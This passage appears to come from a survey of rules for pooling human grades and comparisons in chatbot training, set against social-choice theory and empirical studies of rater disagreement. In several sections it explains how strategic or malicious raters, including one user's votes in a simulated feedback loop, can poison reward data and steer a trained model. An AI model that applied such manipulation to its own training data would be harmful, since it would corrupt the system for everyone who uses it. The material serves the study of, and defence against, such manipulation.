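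B's two supporters can't undo this. They already give A a 0, and giving B a 4 would raise its average only to 2.2. If all five raters give whichever of A and B they prefer the highest grade and the other the lowest, averaging becomes a majority vote, as it did with relative grading, and A wins. Strategic raters remove the information about strength of feeling that was the main reason for averaging.

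With the median, B's two supporters cannot stop A from winning, because the grades from A's three supporters keep A's median at 4 and B's at 3.

This example favours the median in that the raters who want to change the result are a majority under averaging but a minority under the median. When the grades are more spread out, one dissatisfied rater can be enough to change a median, as the example with X and Y showed.

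### Does the median leave the least room for manipulation?

Balinski and Laraki claim that it does. To measure this, they count the raters who could raise an answer's pooled grade by changing their own grade and the raters who could lower it, then add the two numbers. A rater who could do either counts twice.

| Grades for one answer | Average | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 can raise it, 5 can lower it | Nobody can move it |
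| 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 can raise it, 3 can lower it | 3 can lower it |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 can raise it, 4 can lower it | 3 can raise it, 3 can lower it |

With *n* raters, the worst total is 2*n* for the average and *n* + 1 for any order function. For a panel of five, those totals are 10 and 6. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule meeting their conditions has a lower worst total than the order functions.

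One argument for using the median grade depends on which way raters want to push the result. If a rule uses the highest of five grades, all five raters may be able to raise it, which is dangerous if they all want to. With the median, at most three of the five can push the result in any one direction.

Laslier objects that the median's advantages for grading one answer don't carry over to comparing several, and this applies to strategy too. Under majority judgment, a voter is most likely to affect the winner when two candidates have the same median grade. Voters who prefer the first candidate then want to grade it above that median and the second below it, so they exaggerate just as they would under score voting.

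Such ties are common on a five-point scale. Suppose X has grades of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 from raters 1 to 5, and Y has five 2s. Both medians are 2, and majority judgment picks Y because its lowest grade is higher. Rater 1 prefers X and can make it win by giving Y a 0 instead of a 2.

Laslier also cites studies based on probability models that found both score voting and majority judgment highly manipulable, but acknowledges that the relevance of such models to real votes is unproven. Several American states and cities used a related method, *Bucklin voting*, between about 1910 and 1930. Voters ranked the candidates, and the winner was the first candidate whom half of the voters had placed at a given rank or higher. Many voters named only one candidate, to avoid helping a rival or perhaps just out of habit. These states and cities eventually gave the method up.

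Balinski and Laraki's measure also doesn't account for how far each rater can move the result. If any one of the three raters who gave A a 4 changed it to a 0, A's median would fall from 4 to 0, but its average would fall by only 0.8. A rater who thinks A deserves a 4 has no reason to do this, but a rater paid by a competitor to spoil the data might.

### Answers that few people have graded

Most proofs about the median assume that honest raters outnumber dishonest ones, but that may not be true for every answer. If only one person has graded an answer, that grade is both the median and the average. If two honest raters have given an answer a 0 and a 4, a third can set the median anywhere between them. Allouah and colleagues point out that on platforms with far more items than honest raters can cover, a malicious rater can look for items that nobody else has graded.

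One proposal is to limit each rater's effect. A rule is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing all of one rater's grades never changes any answer's score by more than L. Removing ten raters can then change a score by at most 10 × L, even if they are the only people who graded that answer. The limit applies to each account, so it gives little protection if one person can open thousands of accounts.

If raters can report any number, neither the average nor the median guarantees a limit on how far one rater can move the result. Even with a huge panel, one rater can move the median a long way. If a thousand raters give an answer a 0 and another thousand give it a 100, one more rater can make the median either 0 or 100.

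### The regularized median

Allouah and colleagues' alternative is the *quadratically regularized median*. It gives an answer with grades g₁ to gₙ the score z that minimizes

z² ÷ (2L) + |z − g₁| + |z − g₂| + … + |z − gₙ|

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term penalizes moving away from 0, the score of an ungraded answer. Each rater pulls the score towards their own grade with a strength of 1, however far away that grade is, and the penalty pulls it towards 0 with a strength of z ÷ L.

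If a single rater gives an answer a 100 and L is 1, the two pulls balance when z is 1, so the score is 1. A second grade of 100 would raise the score to 2, and reaching 100 would take a hundred such grades. As L grows, the penalty weakens and the score approaches the ordinary median.

The formula is also equivalent to taking the median of the raters' grades and *n* + 1 fixed votes, evenly spaced from −*n* × L to *n* × L. For the lone rater, the fixed votes are −1 and 1, and the median of −1, 1 and 100 is 1. A rater who only wants to bring one answer's score closer to their own view therefore can't gain by lying. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their full method, Mehestan, is strategy-proof, because a rater's grades also affect how it rescales other raters' grades.

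A simulation tested Mehestan's resistance to malicious raters. Honest raters each graded about 8 percent of the answers, while malicious raters graded every answer and all gave the same random scores. Mehestan recovered the honest opinions better with the limit L set to 0.1 than with no limit. When there were no malicious raters, the limit made Mehestan's results only slightly worse.

### The pull towards the default score

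The limit also reduces the effect of honest raters. The formula uses 0 as its default score, but a developer could use another default by subtracting it from every grade first and adding it back at the end. The choice of default can determine the winner. The table gives the scores in the novelist example when L is 1.

| Default score | A (frank) | B (cautious) | C (vague) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
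| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The raters agree about B and C, so their combined pull easily overcomes the penalty. For A, three raters pull the score up and two pull it down. The net pull is that of only one rater, so A's score stays within 1 point of any default between 0 and 4. With a default of 0, A finishes last, even though it wins under the ordinary median.

A small L can also erase differences between answers' scores. With three raters per answer, a default of 0 and an L of 0.1, every answer whose grades are all 1 or higher gets a score of 0.3. If some answers have more raters than others, the number of raters can affect the score more than their grades do. Ten grades of 2 produce a score of 1, while three grades of 4 produce only 0.3.

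Any rule that limits each rater's effect on a score to L has this problem to some degree. If we remove an answer's raters one at a time, each removal changes the score by at most L, and the score must be back at its default when no raters are left. A panel therefore needs at least 4 ÷ L raters to move a score from a default of 0 to 4, or 40 raters if L is 0.1. With three raters, L would have to be at least 1.33, which is as much as a single grade can move an average of three.

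Allouah and colleagues also offer a resilient version of the average. It sets an allowed range around a regularized median, moves any grade outside that range to the nearest edge, and averages the results. The range widens as more people grade the answer, until the rule gives the ordinary average. On a scale from 0 to 4, their theorem guarantees the ordinary average when an answer has at least 320 raters if L is 0.1, or at least 32 if L is 1.

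## How far can dishonest raters move the trained system?

Limiting how far one rater can move an answer's score doesn't limit how far they can move the trained system, because training can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can remove almost all the benefit of training. Methods that leave raters no reason to lie either need strong assumptions or can perform badly.

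### Raters who care about the final system

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider *k* raters who each compare *n* pairs of answers. Every answer has known features, such as accuracy or length, and each rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Honest raters choose between answers with the Bradley-Terry probabilities that follow from their true weights, while dishonest raters choose as if they had different weights.

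These raters want the trained system to write answers they would reward, and they care about the reward model only as a means to that. The developer wants to maximize *welfare*, the average of all the raters' true rewards. A method is strategy-proof if no rater can expect to get a system they like better by using false weights.

Much of this also applies to grades. A developer can fit weights to a rater's grades, just as to comparisons, and what a rater gains from false weights depends on the trained system, not on whether the rater gives grades or comparisons. The estimates of statistical error don't apply, because they rely on the Bradley-Terry model. The problem of different scales also returns if each rater uses the grades in their own way.

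### One rater against four

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods are not strategy-proof. One maximizes the raters' total reward and the other maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

For the first method, suppose answer X has 0.5 of each of two features, and answer Y has 0.75 of the first feature and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. X wins with a total of 1, against 0.75 for Y. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, X's total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. Rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie can also manipulate the other method.

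The damage can be much greater. The next table uses five raters and follows the pattern of their worst case. Raters 2 to 5 care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 0.25. Rater 1 cares only about humour, with a weight of 1, and no rater cares about emojis.

| | Accuracy | Humour | Emojis | Total if all are honest | Total after rater 1 lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer P | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
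| Answer Q | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Rater 1 pretends to care only about emojis, so the system writes Q. The raters' true total reward falls from 0.99 to 0.01, and rater 1 gains just 0.01.

The lie works because the other four report weak preferences. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1, P's total would be 3.96 and rater 1 couldn't overcome it. A developer could stop this particular lie by rescaling every rater's weights to the same length, but that would also erase real differences in how much raters care.

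### What strategy-proofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. That is 20 percent with five raters and 0.1 percent with a thousand, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature. Each voter becomes a rater whose reward is 1 for their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that such a rule must either always choose the same rater's favourite or have at most two answers that can ever win.

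Suppose the rule always follows rater 1, who likes X best and Y second, while everyone else likes Y best and X least. The rule picks X, which gives a total reward of about 1, when Y would give about *k*. If the rule only chooses between two particular answers, the total can be close to 0, because all the raters may want something else.

Making the rule random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of *k* raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all of them share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. A rule that follows a randomly chosen rater always produces one rater's favourite, for a total value of about 1, whereas the shared second choice would give nearly *k*.

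If rewards can't be negative, this random rule achieves at least 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in expectation. Each rater has a 1 in *k* chance of being drawn, and when drawn gets at least as much as the best compromise would have given them. This guarantee doesn't hold if answers can also harm people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures welfare against choosing at random between two answers, so a bad answer counts as a loss. The random rule can then achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best welfare when a few people feel very strongly about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

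The same paper tested the rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (from 2,387 raters). The loss was limited in all four data sets because none of them had that extreme pattern.

The 1/*k* bound should hold for grades too. The proof depends on what the raters want, and would work the same way if they reported it on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Taking the median of each feature

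To do better than 1/*k*, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what the system can do. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each fit, mark out the range of weights that the rater could plausibly have. More comparisons make the range smaller.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Do this for every combination of plausible weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
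4. Judge each way the system could behave by the lowest reward it would get under any of those medians, and choose the behaviour for which this is highest.

The last step is the pessimistic one, which steers the system away from behaviour that looks good only because there is little data about it.

The method assumes the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, which means the average feature values it can reach form a box. If the weights are known exactly, the system maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Each rater in effect votes for more or less of each feature. A false vote can only move a feature away from what the rater wants, so honesty is always the rater's best strategy.

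Without the box, a rater may gain by lying even when the median for a feature matches their own weight. Suppose three raters weigh two features, and the system must choose between answers X and Y from before.

| | First feature | Second feature | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
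| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Median after rater 1 lies | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

X wins under the medians of the honest reports, but rater 1 prefers Y, which wins whenever the first weight is more than twice the second. Rater 1 can't raise the median for the first feature, since the other two raters' reports keep it at 0.4. But if rater 1 reports 0 for the second feature, its median falls to 0 and Y wins. The raters' true total reward then falls from 1.60 to 1.35.

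With a single feature, a rater whose own weight is the median gains nothing by lying. Here the choice depends on how the two medians compare, so a rater can distort one median to offset the other if they dislike it. If the system could maximize both features at once, all three raters would be satisfied, and rater 1 would have no reason to lie.

The assumption also explains how the method avoids the 1/*k* bound. In the election proof, each answer's only feature is its identity, so the average features are the probabilities of the answers. These must add up to 1, so the system can't raise one without lowering another. A chatbot choosing between the frank, cautious and vague answers to the novelist has the same restriction. The assumption is more plausible for general traits such as length and use of emojis, but even there, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

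### How much incentive remains?

Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategy-proof, because the developer has to estimate the weights. If a rater's true weight is slightly above 0, the estimate may come out negative, so exaggerating can protect the rater's vote. Leaving out logarithms, the most a rater can gain is proportional to

coverage × √(number of features ÷ comparisons per rater)

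Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The coverage number is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some behaviour the system could adopt. Guarantees for honest data usually require good coverage only of the best behaviour, but here the comparisons must cover everything the system might do, because a dishonest rater could push it toward any behaviour.

With honest raters, the shortfall from the best welfare is at most a constant times

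√(features ÷ raters) + coverage × raters × √(features ÷ comparisons per rater)

In this formula, only coverage of the best behaviour matters. The same limit applies if raters exaggerate in whatever way is always safe for them, because exaggeration in the right direction doesn't flip any votes. But adding raters makes the second term larger. Keeping that term constant with twice as many raters takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real loss may be smaller.

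The first term also needs a stronger assumption than it appears to. Its proof treats the median of many raters' weights as close to their average, which is true if opinion is spread evenly around the average. But suppose two thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and one third give it −1. The average is about −0.27, but the median stays at 0.1 however many raters the developer adds, so the system maximizes a feature that lowers welfare.

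### Voting on each question

*Algorithmic Impact* needs no box because it has raters vote between two answers to each question. The system's chance of giving an answer must never fall when a rater switches their vote to it, and must be 100 percent if all raters want it. Every rule of this kind is strategy-proof, because the vote on one question doesn't affect the others and a strong reported preference counts no more than a weak one.

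Ordinary RLHF with pooled comparisons can belong to this family. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, and the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, each person's expected benefit is the same as if the system picked a random rater for each question and followed that rater's choice.

This result is compatible with the finding that existing methods are open to manipulation, because the two papers assume different systems. In *Algorithmic Impact*, the system gives answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, so an answer that 60 percent of raters prefer might appear about 60 percent of the time. In the examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the system always gives the answer with the highest reward, so a small lie can change its behaviour completely. Developers who train a system strongly to maximise reward are closer to the second case.

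### Raters who want the whole order to match theirs

Some raters may care about the pooled order of all the answers. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* assumes each rater wants the pooled ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. It proves that no rule can treat all raters alike, respect unanimity and be strategy-proof with four answers and a number of raters that is a multiple of 4, or with five or more answers and an even number of raters. With three answers or fewer, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise choices, meets all three conditions.

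A computer found the core of the proof by checking the smallest cases, such as five answers and two raters. The shortest known version still requires checking about 200 sets of rankings. A proof assistant has verified the full theorem.

The result is about rankings, but it also applies to grades. Suppose every rater's honest grades for four answers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in order of preference. A strategy-proof rule for grades would then give a strategy-proof rule for rankings, which the result rules out.

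The paper also measures how much a rater can gain by lying. It counts the pairs of answers that the pooled ranking puts in the same order as the rater's true ranking, and divides the count when the rater lies by the count when the rater is honest. This ratio has no limit for Borda scores, which the standard reward-model loss reproduces, because a rater who would get no matching pairs by being honest can get some by lying. With ten answers, a lie under the Kemeny rule can multiply the number of matching pairs by at least 35. Ranking answers by the worst place any rater gives them lowers the maximum to 8, but lets one hostile rater push any answer towards the bottom.

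### Paying for honesty

Payments can remove the incentive to lie without changing how the developer pools the reports. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider hospitals or company departments that share one model and each report a reward function. They prove that, without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answers. They adapt a standard rule from auction theory that charges each group for the loss its report causes the others.

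Suppose the grades in the novelist example are dollar values, and A wins ties. If everyone is honest, the cautious answer B wins by $15 to $12. If rater 1 reports a 0 for B, the frank answer A ties B and wins, which is worth $1 more to rater 1 than B winning. But the other four raters' total drops from $12 to $8, so rater 1 has to pay $4, compared with nothing for reporting honestly.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama 2, using reward models to represent two groups with different priorities. A group got a model it liked better by exaggerating its preferences or size, but the payments cancelled the gain. Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how well the others would have done without that group. Shortcuts, such as reusing model versions saved during the main run, weaken some of the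 guarantees.

This might suit paying customers, but it would be odd to charge hired raters for their opinions. Schemes for hired raters pay them for good work instead. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses *peer prediction*, which scores each rater's reports against other raters' reports, to set payments for comparisons when nobody knows the right answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that such incentives can fail if a rater's pay doesn't rise evenly with the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold. For yes-or-no reports, it offers a scheme in which no other strategy gives a rater a better chance than honesty of reaching any given score. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies contracts that reward careful work. All three deal mainly with raters who want money, and a rater who cares more about what the chatbot will say could accept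 lower pay and lie anyway.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, pay raters in influence. Each rater reports the chance that one answer is better than another, and the developer later finds out from users which was better. After each round, the developer updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

α sets the severity of the penalty. A rater who believes the chance is 70 percent expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting that and 0.30 from claiming to be certain, so the rater expects to keep more influence by being honest. Taking the median doesn't ensure that honesty is a rater's best strategy here, because these raters want the rule to pick their report and may all settle on the same arbitrary number.

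Hao and Duan tested the scheme only on simulated raters. It also needs a correct answer to emerge later, which is unlikely when people disagree about how frank a chatbot should be.

### Do real raters behave this way?

The theorems show what a well-informed rater could gain, but there is little evidence that paid raters falsify their preferences to steer a chatbot. The closest experiments use a game in which one player proposes how to split a few dollars and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed how they played when they knew their choices would train an AI. In an earlier experiment with 213 people, described in WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, those who believed they were training an AI rejected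 unfair offers more often, which cost them money.

People sometimes give up money by rejecting an unfair offer when they know an AI is learning from them. But rejecting an offer isn't lying, and Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the players may not have been thinking about the future.

Ordinary unreliability is better documented than dishonesty. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91 percent of these swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

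Wu also reversed randomly chosen comparisons in a training set. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them, depending on the reward model, halved the average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers. With 10 percent reversed, the model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A few raters who lied at random would therefore do little harm, but a developer who checked only accuracy could miss a larger group. Raters who lie with a purpose could do more damage than those who lie at random.

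Contractors like those who grade answers for OpenAI probably have little opportunity to lie strategically. They would need to guess each other's grades and know how those grades would affect the finished system. A strategy-proof method that might give up most of the welfare would be hard to justify for such a panel.

Feedback from the public is a greater concern, because people with a commercial or political interest can choose to take part. Most users don't seem to have such aims. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that their feedback was mainly about how well the system performed. But a few people may be enough to cause harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated training on user feedback and found that one ordinary user's votes could lastingly change what small language models told everyone else.

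## What happens to each rule when raters are polarized?

When raters are polarized, their grades for an answer cluster at opposite ends of the scale, and the pooling rule determines how much support a divisive answer needs to win. Averaging makes it hard for such an answer to beat a compromise, while taking the median makes it much easier. Which rule is better depends largely on whether the raters hold different values or some of them have made a mistake.

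### How much support does a divisive answer need?

Suppose a share *p* of a large population of raters gives the frank answer A a 4 and the rest give it a 0. Every rater gives the cautious answer B a 3 and the vague answer C a 2.

| Rule | A comes first when | View of a fair compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | *p* is above 1/2 | The larger side gets its favourite |
| Majority vote on each pair | *p* is above 1/2 | The larger side gets its favourite |
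| Borda score | *p* is above 2/3 | An answer should do well against the whole list, so being many people's last choice counts against it |
| Average | *p* is above 3/4 | Supporters' gains must outweigh objectors' losses |
| Lowest grade | *p* is 1 | Anyone can veto an answer |

If more than half of the raters give A a 4, its median grade is 4 and a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. A share *p* of raters prefers A to B, and the same share prefers A to C, so A's Borda score is 2*p*. B's score is 2 − *p*, because a share 1 − *p* prefers it to A and everybody prefers it to C. A therefore leads when *p* is greater than 2/3. An ideal reward model trained on comparisons of all three answers ranks them by Borda score, so it has the same threshold.

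A's average is 4*p*, which has to exceed 3 for A to beat B. Replacing B with A raises each supporter's grade by 1 point and lowers each objector's by 3, so A needs more than three supporters for every objector.

Under the average, the share of raters A needs depends on how good the compromise is. If everyone gave both B and C a 1, A would need only a quarter of the raters, while the median would still require half. Under the median, 51 percent of raters can put A ahead of an answer that everybody grades 3, but 49 percent can't put it ahead of one that everybody grades 1. If the grades mean the same thing to everyone, the median is a strange way to find a compromise.

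The Borda threshold depends on which other answers the developer includes. With *k* answers that everybody ranks below B, it is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 2), so including eight vague answers instead of one would raise it from 67 to 90 percent. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that Borda scores favour bland options over distinctive ones. Here, a developer could make the chatbot blander just by adding weak answers to the comparisons.

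Multiplying grades favours compromise more than adding them does. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but for one person from each half, the products are 4 and 3. In the example with A, a single 0 makes the product 0, so A again needs everybody's support. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, A would need about 86 percent support, so the result depends on where the scale starts.

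### Why small panels give unstable results

Suppose *p* is 0.55. The median for the whole population is 4, but a random panel of five gives A a median of 0 whenever it includes at least three objectors, which happens 41 percent of the time. The average for the population is 2.2, and a panel's average varies around this with a standard error of

4 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.9

Each rule is least reliable when support for A is close to that rule's threshold. The table shows how often a panel of five picks a different winner than the whole population would.

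| Raters who give A a 4 | Population's winner by median | Panels that differ | Population's winner by average | Panels that differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 percent | A | 41 percent | B | 26 percent |
| 70 percent | A | 16 percent | B | 53 percent |
| 90 percent | A | 1 percent | A | 8 percent |

The median isn't always less reliable, but its errors are larger because a single rater can move it from 4 to 0. These errors become less frequent only slowly as the panel grows. With 101 raters and *p* at 0.55, the median is still 0 about 16 percent of the time.

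A developer who takes the median of each small panel may not end up with the median rule. Suppose a reward model learns by least squares from many answers like A, each graded by its own panel of five. With *p* at 0.55, 59 percent of these answers get a 4 and 41 percent get a 0, so the model learns a score of about 2.4, which is close to the average of 2.2 and well below B's score of 3. A would need about 64 percent support to beat B, instead of the just over half it needs under the median rule.

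Medians can also be unreliable when opinion isn't polarized. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) simulated voters spread along a line in a bell curve, with one candidate at the exact centre and therefore the best choice. Random samples of voters chose between this candidate and another. When majority rule and the median disagreed, majority rule was right more than 16 times as often as the median. A majority vote compares each voter's opinions of the two candidates, whereas the candidates' median grades may come from different voters.

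### The theorem about polarized pairs

The median and majority rule have the same threshold in the first table because of a theorem by Balinski and Laraki. They call two options polarized if no rater grades both options higher than another rater does. A and B fit this definition because everyone gives B the same grade.

Balinski and Laraki prove that majority judgment is the only rule for grades that agrees with majority rule on every polarized pair while also treating all raters alike and all answers alike, satisfying independence and monotonicity, and always producing a complete order. They set ties aside and assume the scale has enough grades for raters to grade two answers differently whenever they prefer one to the other.

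The proof uses the fact that these rules depend only on the list of grades each answer received, not on which rater gave which grade. We can therefore reassign the grades among the raters so that the rater who gives the first answer its highest grade gives the second its lowest, and so on. This makes the pair polarized without changing the rule's result, so the result has to match the majority vote under the reassigned grades.

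The three-rater panel that showed how the median can overrule a majority is a good illustration.

| | Real raters | Rearranged raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Second answer | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Majority's choice | First, by 2 to 1 | Second, by 2 to 1 |

Majority judgment picks the second answer. In effect, it takes a majority vote among imaginary raters who disagree as much as the grades allow. The theorem is a good reason to use majority judgment if the real raters disagree that much and the developer wants the majority to win, but a weak one if the raters are less polarized. Real electorates are usually only partly polarized. In the French poll of 2012, 47 percent of voters fitted this pattern of disagreement for François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy, and nearly three quarters did for the far-left Philippe Poutou and the far-right Marine Le Pen.

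Agreeing with majority rule also protects against exaggeration, which is most tempting when raters are polarized. Hollande would still have won under majority judgment if 86 percent of the voters who preferred Sarkozy had given Sarkozy the top grade and Hollande the bottom one. Most of these voters had already graded Sarkozy above his median and Hollande below his, so exaggerating couldn't move either median. It would have changed their averages, though. On a scale from 0 to 6, Sarkozy's would have risen from 2.48 to 2.94 and Hollande's would have fallen from 3.00 to 2.56, putting Sarkozy ahead.

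### The minority's lack of influence

Because the median doesn't depend on how far the other grades lie from it, it limits the effect of exaggeration but also hides how strongly raters feel. When *p* is 0.55, the developer can't tell from A's pooled grade whether nearly half the raters mildly prefer something else or find the answer useless.

The main objection to using the median for polarized raters is that it neglects half of them. Laslier argues that this conflicts with democracy as the participation of everyone. Balinski and Laraki reply that under majority judgment an intense minority sometimes defeats an apathetic majority. This can happen, but their own theorem rules it out for polarized pairs, where the majority wins however strongly the minority objects.

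A majority may not get what it wants when there are many possible answers between the two extremes. In *On choosing the alternative with the best median evaluation* (Laslier, 2012), voters are spread along a line, and a majority prefers a central policy to the one with the best median. Laslier found that alternatives like this central policy also give people more total utility. The theorem allows the majority to lose here because people at one end of the line may dislike both options, so the pair isn't polarized in Balinski and Laraki's sense. This result matters for AI training too, because a chatbot can usually write something between a frank answer and a cautious one.

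How unfair it is to overrule 45 percent of raters depends on whether they are always the same people. Nitzan and Nitzan quote an earlier argument that a majority's power to decide leaves many losers who are likely to feel alienated, but that this power is less menacing when no permanent group holds it. Suppose raters split 55 to 45 on each of a hundred questions. If the splits are unrelated, a typical rater loses about 45 times. If the same 45 percent are always in the minority, they lose all hundred times. A reward model could make a lasting division worse, because it applies what it learned from one answer to all similar ones.

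### Mistakes and differences in values

So far we have treated every 0 as a real objection. Suppose instead that answer A gives the boiling point of ethanol correctly, but 45 percent of raters give it a 0 because they misremember the figure. Averaging would then be a poor choice, because A would score 2.2 and lose to an evasive answer that everybody grades 3.

The median suits this case because each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If their errors are independent, a panel of five gives the correct answer a 4 in 59 percent of cases, and a panel of 101 does so in 84 percent. This is an example of Condorcet's *jury theorem*, from 1785. But checking the fact is better than using any pooling rule, because if only 45 percent of people know the right figure, a panel of 101 is right just 16 percent of the time, and adding raters makes it less accurate.

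The average handles other mistakes better. If raters share a standard and their grades miss it by small random amounts in both directions, averaging cancels the errors efficiently. When the errors follow a bell curve, the average of about 64 raters is as precise as the median of 100.

When raters hold different values, there is no correct grade, so the developer has to choose between the views of compromise in the first table. The average seems the best of those rules if grades are honest and comparable, because it reflects how much each side gains or loses. If raters exaggerate, it loses this advantage because it turns into a majority vote. If the same two groups disagree repeatedly, a developer might prefer a bridging rule, which requires approval from both.

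A developer can partly separate mistakes from values by asking the same raters to grade A again some weeks later. Only about 45 percent of the people who gave a 0 would do so again if the 0s were pure chance, while nearly all would if the 0s reflected settled views. Someone with a fixed false belief would also repeat their grade, so the developer should ask for reasons as well.

### What four studies of real raters found

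Some people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, for cases where one person scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 such cases. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers attributed 57 percent of the cases to people having no real preference and another 32 percent to preferences formed on the spot, for example about a neutral reply to whether Kanye West is a good role model. The cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these percentages don't show how common such grades are overall.

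They also studied 100 people who had scored how harmful various requests were. A person's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, which helps explain why removing the least consistent raters changed so many majority verdicts. Inconsistency was therefore not just random noise that cancels out. But part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could then also remove people with more permissive views.

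Other raters seem to understand a text in the same way but draw the line in different places. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of the 950 test posts on which the raters disagreed, 42.6 percent were split only between hate speech and offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that led to their decision. When two raters labelled one of these posts differently, their highlighted words overlapped substantially in 73 percent of cases, so careless reading is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. The raters might still hold similar values and differ only in how strictly they use the word "hate".

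Muhumuza and colleagues then trained the language model BERT to label the posts. When trained on majority labels, it was right on about 80 percent of the posts where raters had agreed and 58 percent of the disputed ones. Training on the share of raters who chose each label barely changed these results. A version with a separate output for each of 106 raters did worse on the disputed posts, at 55 percent. Low accuracy is hard to interpret when raters dispute the right label. A clearer problem is that the model trained on majority labels was overconfident. When it was wrong about a post on the border between the hate speech and offensive labels, its confidence averaged 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for the version with separate outputs.

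Even when disagreement follows lasting divisions among raters, small panels may not reveal them. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) examined four data sets on toxic and hateful language in *Are we chasing ghosts?* For each comment, they looked for any group of at least three raters that was not itself polarized. In the two data sets with about five raters per comment, some comments had no such group. In the two with roughly 70 to 120, every comment had one. If five raters give grades of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, for example, any three of them include two whose grades are far apart, so no group can explain the split, whatever its members have in common.

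Estimates of how much groups explain polarization improved little beyond 20 raters per comment, but NVIDIA's data has only three or four grades per answer. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that polarization was often related to raters' gender and ethnicity, although many of the effects were small. They also warn against combining grades for different comments before looking for such patterns. If women object to one comment and men object to another, women's and men's combined grades can look identical.

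Raters may also appear to disagree only because the developer asks for a single best answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people in Malaysia judged whether chatbot answers were acceptable, and could accept as many as they liked. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. For 79 percent of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two raters. The researchers illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

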